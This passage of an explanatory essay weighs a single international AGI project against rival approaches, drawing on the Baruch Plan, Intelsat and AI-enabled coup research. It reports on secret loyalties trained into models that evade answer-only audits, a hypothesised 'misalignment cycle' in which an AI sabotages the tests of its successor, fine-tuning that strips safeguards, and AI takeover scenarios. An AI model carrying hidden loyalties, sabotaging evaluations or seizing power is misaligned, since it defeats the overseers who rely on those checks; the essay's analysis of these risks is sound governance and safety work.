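China's behaviour matters most. Barnett and Scher suggest watching its data centres, chip production and AI experts, since experts who suddenly stop publishing may have joined a secret project. A better test would be for the United States to begin a limited, reversible slowdown and offer to continue it if China slowed down too. If China accelerated instead, supporters of dominance would have much better evidence than they have now. If China slowed down, the United States would still need to check that the work had not moved somewhere hidden.

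## A single international project to build AGI

A government could invite its rivals to build AGI jointly instead of trying to outpace a careless foreign developer. The proposal appeals to people who accept the weakest-link claim but expect a dominance strategy to end in war or tyranny. Each member would close its own frontier projects and get a share in the joint one. Careful developers would have less reason to hurry, since no member would expect another to reach AGI first and dictate terms.

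### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposal to a report for the US State Department by consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants did not trust inspections to keep national atomic programmes peaceful, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and similar materials and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries would run civilian power stations under licence. The agency would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

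Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he wanted an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that this monopoly would make inspection easier, because anyone else seen running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face swift punishment, and the great powers could not use their Security Council vetoes to prevent it.

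Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time, within three months of a treaty taking effect. They would punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain.

The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it never took effect. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

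Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would not have saved it. One was that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan made it give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

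Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept such risks. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, adds that the United States was quickly bringing its troops home and did not want to face the Soviet army in Europe without the bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme, the historian David Holloway reports in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

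Baruch made the veto his main issue, but Wallace thought it hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, even without the Security Council's approval. The monopoly would therefore have depended on their willingness to fight. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan, which would have turned international control into a dominance strategy.

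Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies this history to superintelligence and suggests that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments later agreed on a weaker arrangement for atomic energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

But one failure is not much evidence, and some of the differences between AI and atomic energy make agreement harder while others make it easier. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies build AI, that knowledge of it is widespread, and that its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. Extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but better AI may always be worth having. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers are less hostile to each other and know more about each other. They also think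 the two sides might have found a fair bargain more easily in 1946 if they had been about equally strong. American AI companies are at most about a year ahead of Chinese ones, so a joint project may be easier to negotiate now than it would be if the United States widened the gap.

### Two designs for a joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an organisation that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same body alongside a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone else may use for training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft terms for such a cap, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

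In January 2026, Forethought published a more detailed design, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The original Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Any country; the United States and China might start it with a group of supporters | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and very large companies may buy in |
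| Who votes | No voting rule | Member countries, in proportion to their equity; the United States has 52% |
| Who holds the models | One isolated, heavily guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights; half the computing power is in the United States |
| What outsiders may not do | Train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval |
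| How members enforce this | Cloud companies block large training runs; governments track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that do not comply | Countries that comply get a share of the profits, access to AI and trade in AI products; the rest lose all AI-related trade |

The second limit is a thousand times higher than the first. To exceed it, a member country would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors verify that the new model could not automate much AI research. Another note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. This might make companies more willing to cooperate, but it is uncertain whether developers can separate these abilities.

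The designs also differ greatly in how fast the project would move. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, and would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. MacAskill's project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they otherwise would, and would eventually build superintelligence. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead long enough to let the project pause for months when progress becomes most dangerous.

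MAGIC's caution makes sense if the ban works, since nobody else would be catching up. If outsiders can evade the ban, a project that waits for proof of safety may fall behind them. People can already download models far more capable than GPT-4, and a ban on new training runs would not change that. MacAskill's project is better prepared for cheating, but it takes more risks of its own even if nobody cheats.

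### American control of the vote

MacAskill modelled his voting rules on those of the original Intelsat, which he and Rose Hadshar describe in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the satellites. This gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, another 8.5% was enough if members still hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

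The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. They expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the vote. MacAskill likewise proposes that members negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI could greatly increase American power, so the allies might have no bargaining power left by then.

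Under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. They include which company builds the AGI, what values and loyalties it has, when to release it, which countries are complying and how to amend the treaty.

The other eight founders have 15% of the equity between them, complying countries share 10%, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. If major decisions need two thirds of all equity, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, nearly everything the other founders have. But companies may buy equity without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only the other 77% counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the vote and could make every major decision alone, including rewriting the treaty.

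In MacAskill's summary of the plan, any major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, a safeguard that the draft treaty omits. With nine founders, any four could block the United States. Without this safeguard, the allies may have only a share of the profits and no real veto.

Two physical safeguards would give the allies some power even if the United States ignored the rules. Each founder would hold part of the information needed to decrypt the model's weights, and at least six of the nine would have to combine their parts. Each founder's leaders could also shut down the project's data centres. Encryption protects stored weights better than a model in use, however, because the computers running it normally need the decrypted weights. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the shutdown switches. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*,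 he mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips.

The allies could offer to share the cost with the United States, supply researchers and guarantee access to equipment such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold that equipment or to build a rival AGI, as European countries created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. MacAskill thinks these threats would become more credible if governments believed superintelligence was close.

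Even so, he leaves the United States in charge from day to day, because he thinks it would refuse anything else. The allies would help approve a safety policy, but the United States could decide most of what happened under it. The project would therefore be about as careful as the American government. Its main advantage over a purely American project would be making it harder for one country to use the AGI to dominate the others.

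### Finding secret projects

A joint monopoly still needs a ban on everyone outside it. Suppose the joint project has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and some careless developers continue in secret with a 20% risk each. If inspectors have a chance d of finding and closing each secret project in time, and there are n of them, the total risk is

1 − 0.99 × [1 − 0.2(1 − d)]ⁿ

| Chance of finding each secret project in time | Total risk with one secret project | Total risk with five |
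|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.8% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 10.9% | 41.5% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| 99% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

These figures assume that the projects fail independently and that inspectors are equally likely to find each one. A very safe joint project achieves little if inspectors often miss its competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt with no joint project, which has the same difficulty.

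Baruch's argument that a monopoly makes cheating obvious works less well for AI. A plant that made bomb material would have been suspicious in itself. But a data centre can look much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to know what its chips were doing.

Hausenloy and colleagues would rely on cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs. They cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model. But they admit that better algorithms will make computing power a less reliable measure of danger, and that MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, as in the earlier example, the limit would have to fall to about a thousandth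 of its starting level in ten years, and inspectors would have far more computers to watch.

MacAskill tries to reduce the incentive to cheat. Non-member countries that did not train forbidden models or attack the members would receive some of the profits, access to AI models and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join later.

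China might still find the offer poor. Complying countries would split 10% of the project's equity, half in equal shares and half by population, so China would get only about 1% unless it bought more. The promise about its sovereignty would come from countries that might soon be able to break it without risk to themselves. If China refused, the project would not have removed the risk from a careless foreign developer, and its members would in effect be following a dominance strategy.

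### Members who leave with what they have learned

A joint project can also shorten the time a future rival needs to catch up. Baruch estimated that another country would take several years to make an atomic bomb from scratch. But once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might make a bomb in 12 months, or less if it had prepared secretly.

A country that left an AGI project might take copies of its models, or at least researchers who knew how to build them. It could then start almost level with the project, while an outsider might be months behind. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide researchers into separate groups, bar them from similar projects afterwards and threaten them with prison if they revealed secrets. These rules might restrain individuals, but a government that left could release its own citizens from them. MacAskill's draft treaty has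 no terms for withdrawal, so it leaves open whether a departing country must return or destroy anything.

Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, but domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. A rival satellite network mostly costs the original owner money, but a rival AGI project could bring back the danger that the single project was meant to remove.

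In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one participant replies that an AGI project would not have to share so much. It could give founders only encrypted pieces of the weights and require strong security from its contractors. Membership would also reduce each country's reason to build its own AGI. This probably restrains a member that is satisfied, but the effect is weakest when the member is angry enough to leave.

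The location of the data centres matters too. The American consultants of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants widely so that a breakdown would leave a balance of power. If Intelsat for AGI broke down, the United States would have half the computing power, unless its allies managed to shut it off. MAGIC would put everything at a single site, which a small host such as Singapore might struggle to protect from a larger state.

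### A convention when AGI is close

Governments might refuse to create any of this until AGI seems imminent. MacAskill has therefore also proposed, for Forethought, a convention that would begin once AI crossed an agreed threshold. An expert panel would judge whether it had, using measures such as AI test scores, investment and economic growth. Ideally the panel would act before AI could seize power and before any country was too strong for others to threaten.

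The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month when the panel gave the signal. Other countries that verifiably paused and did not steal model weights could send delegates, though the United States would probably still make the final decisions. The delegates would draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital minds. They could agree to build AGI through an international project or to extend the pause.

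MacAskill thinks the United States could accept this if its lead were well over a month. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best American models in December 2026, so a month in which only American companies stopped would shrink that lead by about a third. A joint pause would shrink it much less if China really stopped.

A month is very short for so much diplomacy. Intelsat's founders were friendly countries negotiating over satellites, and they still took two years to sign temporary terms. MacAskill expects governments to do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens before a new country adopts a constitution, and to use AI to help them deliberate. He acknowledges that the convention might start too late if progress took only days or weeks, but he considers that unlikely.

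A reader of the plan objected that the experts might announce an explosion in AI progress that never came. Governments might also wait for the announcement while dangers from gradual progress built up, or make generous promises because they did not expect to have to keep them.

### The project as an accidental world government

Suppose a joint project succeeds, its AI does what its operators want, and no secret rival appears. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the project might then become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

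By default, the project's governing board would decide whose instructions and values the AGI follows. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would then be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and it would give away some of its power only if it chose to.

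This argument holds only if alignment works, because otherwise the AI would be in control instead of the board. Progress must also be very fast, continue for a long time and depend little on people outside the project, such as chip suppliers, and other governments must fail to intervene in time. If progress were slow or competitors soon caught up, ordinary politics could continue. Forethought does not think anyone can yet rule out the more extreme case.

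Outsiders' ability to stop an AGI project from abusing its power depends on who runs it. A government could take over a company that became too powerful. Other countries could threaten a national project with war or cut off its chipmaking equipment until it shared its models. A joint project would end the race between the rivals that joined it, but it would be harder to restrain because its members might include the countries best able to apply that pressure.

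Most of the restraint must therefore come from inside the project, which is one reason Forethought favours involving several democratic governments rather than one. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The AGI's rules should also prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. But the 2025 report on Intelsat leaves open whether any mechanism could enforce promises against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The allies' votes would help most before that point, while they could still stop the training or withhold equipment.

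Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country might seize power after AGI by creating billions of digital citizens. Equal votes for each country would give each person in a very small state far more influence than each American. But fixed shares could become badly unrepresentative as populations changed.

The preference for democracies over a worldwide vote is more controversial. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, whereas going from several hundred million people to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

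These figures are clearer evidence for democratic government than for excluding most of humanity. The excluded countries would have good reason to fear the project, and perhaps to steal its models or attack it. MacAskill accepts that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only international arrangement the United States would join. A UN project would be more legitimate, but a permanent member of the Security Council could block it, as the Soviet Union could in 1946.

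He has since become less sure that an international project is desirable at all. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that automating AI research will speed up progress only moderately and that companies will solve alignment for commercial reasons. Slower progress would make an accidental world government less likely. If even careless companies had a commercial reason to build aligned AI, step 4 of the weakest-link argument would be weaker, and so would the case for any single project.

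## Dictatorship, coups and single points of failure

An actor able to stop every other AI developer could use that power for many other purposes, and its leaders might seize control of a country or the world. This applies whether the actor is a company that has carried out a pivotal act, a government that has won a race or the board of an international project. If the actor's AI failed, there might be no independent developer left to notice the problem or limit the damage.

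### Who has to obey in a coup

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking could remove this limit. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

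Research on past coups supports the claim that obedience matters. A 2014 study by Singh, discussed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), treats a coup as a coordination problem within the armed forces. Whether a unit obeys depends partly on who seems to be in control and how much support it expects that side to get. Governments can make a coup harder by dividing their forces between rival commands. Someone who controlled an army of robots would not need to persuade its units to obey, and dividing the army would achieve little if the same person controlled every part. This is untested, since nobody has attempted a coup with such an army.

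A plotter might not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening. Generals will probably be wary of fully autonomous weapons, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that fear of falling behind a rival country could make generals adopt them before the safeguards are ready.

Democracies now decline more often because elected leaders gradually expand their own powers than because of classic coups, and AI could help these leaders too. Mass surveillance used to require many people, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour involved. Strikes are also a weaker threat to a ruler whose AI can do the strikers' jobs.

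AI companies are already replacing some of their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures showing that Anthropic's AI, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

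People still set the main research directions and approve major decisions such as releasing a model, so these figures don't show that a chief executive could already plot alone. But fewer employees now see the work that might reveal a plot.

### Secret loyalties and private access

A head of state who openly ordered an army to obey only him would meet resistance. A secret loyalty avoids this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately given to an AI, to advance a particular actor's interests. The head of an AI company might order the company's AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next model and have each model pass it on to its successor. The armed forces could eventually buy a system with the same loyalty and fail to detect it in their tests.

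Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train basic secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that audits that examine only a model's answers can miss them. They also mention a frontier model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can favour one person's opinions, though not that anyone planned it. Whether a loyalty could survive several generations of retraining is still disputed.

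Kwon and colleagues think defenders have one advantage, which is that a secret loyalty must serve somebody in particular, so investigators have something more definite to look for than general misalignment. The hardest loyalties to find would probably be those without a fixed trigger, where the AI continually judges when and how to help its master. The researchers want to build examples of many kinds of secret loyalty and measure how well existing defences detect them.

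A plotter could also restrict the best AI to a small group, perhaps citing security. The AI could help them design weapons, hack into military robots that others had already deployed, or find weaknesses in a constitution.

A single project would make both methods easier because it would have no competitors that it had to keep up with or that could expose it, as Forethought argued about a merger. Suppose each outside team has a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty. At least one of five independent teams would then find it 83% of the time. The advantage shrinks if all five use the same tests.

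"AI-Enabled Coups" gives a fictional example in which the American government merges all frontier AI development under one director in 2030. The director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then gives later systems a secret loyalty. Outside inspectors miss it because the project is far ahead of them, and the armed forces deploy the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. The story does not indicate how likely a coup is, but it shows how the conditions reinforce one another, since the researchers the director replaced might have reported the secret loyalty.

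One person could use an AGI project to seize power whether a company or a government runs it. Forethought points out that a private AGI would by default follow the chief executive or the company's governance rules, which nobody designed to handle political power. The chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Elected governments have more legitimacy and more experience of restraining leaders, but a president already commands an army.

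### Checks that a ruler cannot remove

The obvious defences are audits for secret loyalties, monitoring of how staff use the AI, and security strong enough to stop insiders or hackers from tampering with its training. A participant in an online discussion of "AI-Enabled Coups" suggested never training a version that does whatever it is told. Another participant found this plausible and proposed that companies make such versions only for particular safety tests, then delete them.

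A powerful leader could abolish many of these defences, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this but reply that one person can't remove all of them, that the ones a leader could remove would be harder to remove if most people understood their purpose, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity.

Adding checks helps only if the same people cannot disable all of them. Suppose three independent bodies can each halt a project, and a plotter has a 30% chance of winning over each one. The plotter then has a 2.7% chance of winning over all three. If one president can replace the heads of all three, that chance may be close to 30%. An international project could do better than a national one here if the other governments really can shut it down.

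Fear of a coup can also make matters worse. Another participant in the same discussion worried that leaders who took the danger seriously would put their allies in charge of AI companies, or speed up the race with China, to make sure their own side carried out any coup.

### The better an AI obeys

A safe AI is also more useful to whoever controls it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity for its own purposes, but an aligned one might do so on its controllers' orders. Nobody can use an AI to carry out a long, complicated plan unless it reliably follows that plan, so work that prevents a takeover by a misaligned AGI may make a takeover by an AGI's controllers more likely.

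Suppose there is a 20% chance that a project's AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that its controllers use it to take over. The total risk is 28%. If better alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover to 5%, the total falls to 14.5%. But if the same work makes the AI easier to misuse, and the chance of misuse rises to about 24%, the total returns to about 28%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is logically necessary. For example, an AI aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would have no outsiders to sacrifice. They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI shares its controllers' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps following them when their goals change. A dictator whose long-term plans change would need dynamic alignment. Static alignment is harder to misuse, but it may turn into misalignment as people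 change their minds.

The usual methods for aligning AI can train a model towards almost any goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones people prefer. Developers use this to make models refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with enough access to a model can remove the refusals with more training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method that replaces much of the human feedback with an AI's, acknowledges that the method could also make harmful systems easier to train. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, but someone who can correct an AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

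Experiments support the claim that a small amount of extra training can undo a current model's safeguards. The conclusion that alignment work will make the people who control AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe rests on argument, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it speculative. They also looked at only a few methods in a field that changes quickly.

A single project could reduce misuse by ordinary users and thieves, because fewer people would have access to its models. It would do much less to prevent misuse by its own designers or the government overseeing them. A project meant to stop all other developers also needs an AI willing to disable other people's computers against their will. An AI that refused to help anybody seize power might refuse that order too, while one that obeyed it might also obey a coup leader. Designers could require several governments to approve the AI's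 actions, but they would then have to make that rule hard to change.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which keeps an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, and on AI control, which limits the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. They think this research may be less useful to a would-be dictator than methods for steering an AI's goals precisely. An AI that resisted all changes to its goals would also be hard to misuse, but nobody could correct it if its original goals were wrong.

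### One project's mistakes

A single project could fail even if nobody in it wanted power. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI that works on AI research influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that might reveal the problem. Each generation is then more capable than the last and still misaligned. They report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately given misaligned goals. This is good evidence that the tests are weak, but the full cycle remains hypothetical.

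In a single AGI project, closely related AI systems might do most of the work and also check it. With several developers, a flaw that spread through one company's models might never reach another's, and the second company could help detect or contain it. But the second company could also cause a catastrophe itself. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would contain half of the other's failures. The total risk is then 4.9%, almost the same as the 5% risk from one developer alone. Adding an equally risky developer therefore reduces the total risk only if each can contain about half of the other's failures or more.

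Much of the economy already depends on a few AI developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, and warns that one failure could therefore affect many companies at once. Businesses can now switch to another supplier, but they couldn't if there were only a single project.

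A single project would have one advantage over competing companies, which is that it would have time to wait for people. Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company in a close race has a strong reason to remove that delay by letting AI make the decisions. A worldwide monopoly would be under less pressure to do so, though a national project racing China might be under just as much.

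The project could train a second AI by different methods and have a separate team use it to inspect the first. That would restore some of the independence, as long as the project's director couldn't disband the team. Pistillo and colleagues also want an American government body to write a standard for disclosing how much review and decision-making developers have handed to AI. Companies currently report this voluntarily, and each chooses its own measures.

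### Rule that nobody can end

A concentration of power can be harmful but temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Rulers have lost power through elections, mutinies, popular uprisings, foreign pressure and their own deaths. AI that replaced soldiers and watched everyone could weaken several of these checks. A world government that could stop all rival developers would also face no foreign power able to support its opponents.

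Death might stop limiting how long a ruler's power lasts as well. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better?* imagines an AI that enforces a constitution exactly as its founders intended, as if the American Supreme Court could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and had to accept their answers. Technology might also let a ruler live indefinitely.

A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has about an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.1%, the dictatorship would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years. History shows that regimes end, but it can't show how often they would end under a ruler with such AI.

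The argument also depends on timing. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* predicts that if AI causes an explosion in technology, many new ways of making power last will arrive in quick succession. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three, though this figure is a personal judgement. One reader asked whether any set of values would last if several institutions had these ways of keeping power and disagreed with each other. A world with several powers might keep changing for longer, though perhaps through wars.

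Temporary rules like Intelsat's would restrain a ruler only if, when the rules expired, the other parties still controlled something essential, such as the project's chips or the keys to its models.

### If power concentrates without a plan

Supporters of a single project can reply that keeping developers separate does not prevent a dictatorship. A head of state could use a company's AI to seize power, and the first company to automate AI research might leave all its competitors behind. Critics should therefore count only the risk that the project adds. If the chance of a coup were 10% with several developers and 14% with one, the project would add four percentage points. Someone who expects one company to win anyway might even think a well-designed public project would reduce the danger.

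This reply is strongest if one developer is likely to pull far ahead of the others. In late 2026 the leading American companies were still roughly level, but that might change once AI does most of their research.

Everyone can also lose power. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that even if people could align AI with particular people or groups, society as a whole might move towards results that nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake. A single authority might be able to stop this where competing governments and companies could not, but it would have to want to, and it might be the main beneficiary of the change.

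### Whether extinction is worse than tyranny

The strongest reply is that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. In an online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

Davidson, by contrast, leans towards seeing human takeover as the worse outcome in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He argues that developers train AI to be kind and honest, and can give it far closer oversight than people get from evolution or society. He adds that a person who seizes control of the world is likely to be unusually selfish and may be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely for an AI. A superintelligent AI might also, in his view, avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler would make.

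Davidson gives several reasons for doubt. If an AI seizes power, part of its training has already failed, and its values could be much stranger than any person's. Future AI may also get most of its training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. A human ruler who had everything he wanted might have less reason to mistreat people. Davidson calls the note rough and gives no probabilities, and he bases most of his case on extrapolating from how present models behave.

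Davidson's comparison also differs from the one between extinction and tyranny, because an AI that took over might leave people alive and a human dictator might not mind if humanity died out. For people alive today, an AI that kills everyone is worse than almost any dictatorship that lets them live. His argument is more persuasive about the long-term future, which an AI with good values might use better than a cruel ruler would.

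If extinction is certain to be worse than tyranny, how much worse depends heavily on how long the tyranny would last. The table gives the largest added risk of tyranny worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It counts only permanent losses, so it leaves out the suffering under a dictatorship that eventually falls.

| Chance that the tyranny is permanent | If permanent tyranny destroys half the value of the future | If it destroys 90% |
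|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points | 11 points |
| 50% | 4 points | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

Someone who expects dictators to keep falling can therefore accept a lot of political risk to prevent extinction. If they instead expect AI to make dictatorship permanent, they can accept little more political risk than the extinction risk it removes, and less than that if a ruler might inflict vast suffering. No evidence settles which row of the table is right, and nobody has measured the chance of either disaster.

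The earlier break-even test for a single project assumed that technical and political disasters were independent. Suppose instead that they cannot both happen, because a dictator needs an AI that obeys and a misaligned one would not obey. In the six-developer example, if the project's technical risk is 5%, the highest acceptable political risk falls only from 19.9% to 18.9%.

A larger effect is that a coup attempt can make an AI takeover more likely. A participant in the discussion of "AI-Enabled Coups" argued that a coup leader would have to trust the AI, since most people would oppose the plot and so could not help supervise the AI. Suppose one project leader in ten attempts a coup, and that an attempt raises the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 25%. The project's average risk of an AI takeover is then 7%. Some apparent human dictators might be temporary front men for an AI.

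The same participant also disputed the idea that a coup might save humanity by ending the race before a misaligned AI could take over. They argued that if an AI seized a country and handed power to the person who ordered the coup, alignment was probably working fairly well, so the AI might never have taken over even without the coup. Another participant doubted this, because a misaligned AI might find it convenient to leave the human ruler in place for a while.

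Some measures reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest less racing, inspections by outsiders with full access to the models, and clear legal liability for harm. A government could introduce all of these without merging its AI developers.

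## Restraining the least careful developer without a single project

Every plan for a single controlling power relies on step 4 of the weakest-link argument, the claim that persuasion, norms and ordinary regulation will not get careless developers to take adequate precautions in time. Step 4 would be false if governments could force every developer to take them. The case for such a power would also fail if all developers could slow down or stop together, or if the rest of the world could survive one developer's failure.

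### Binding rules

American law so far mostly makes developers disclose their precautions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Each company writes its own framework, so a careless one can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The largest fine for a violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company with these duties.

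New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. At the same time, two members of Congress, one from each party, were circulating a draft federal bill. That September, the lead sponsors of three state laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that AI agents had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, which they called a warning shot.

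The White House chose self-regulation instead. The one-page accord Trump signed with the AI companies calls for four levels of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A moral obligation mostly restrains companies that would have been fairly careful anyway. Trump opposes broad limits on AI, but the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may lead Congress to try again, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026).

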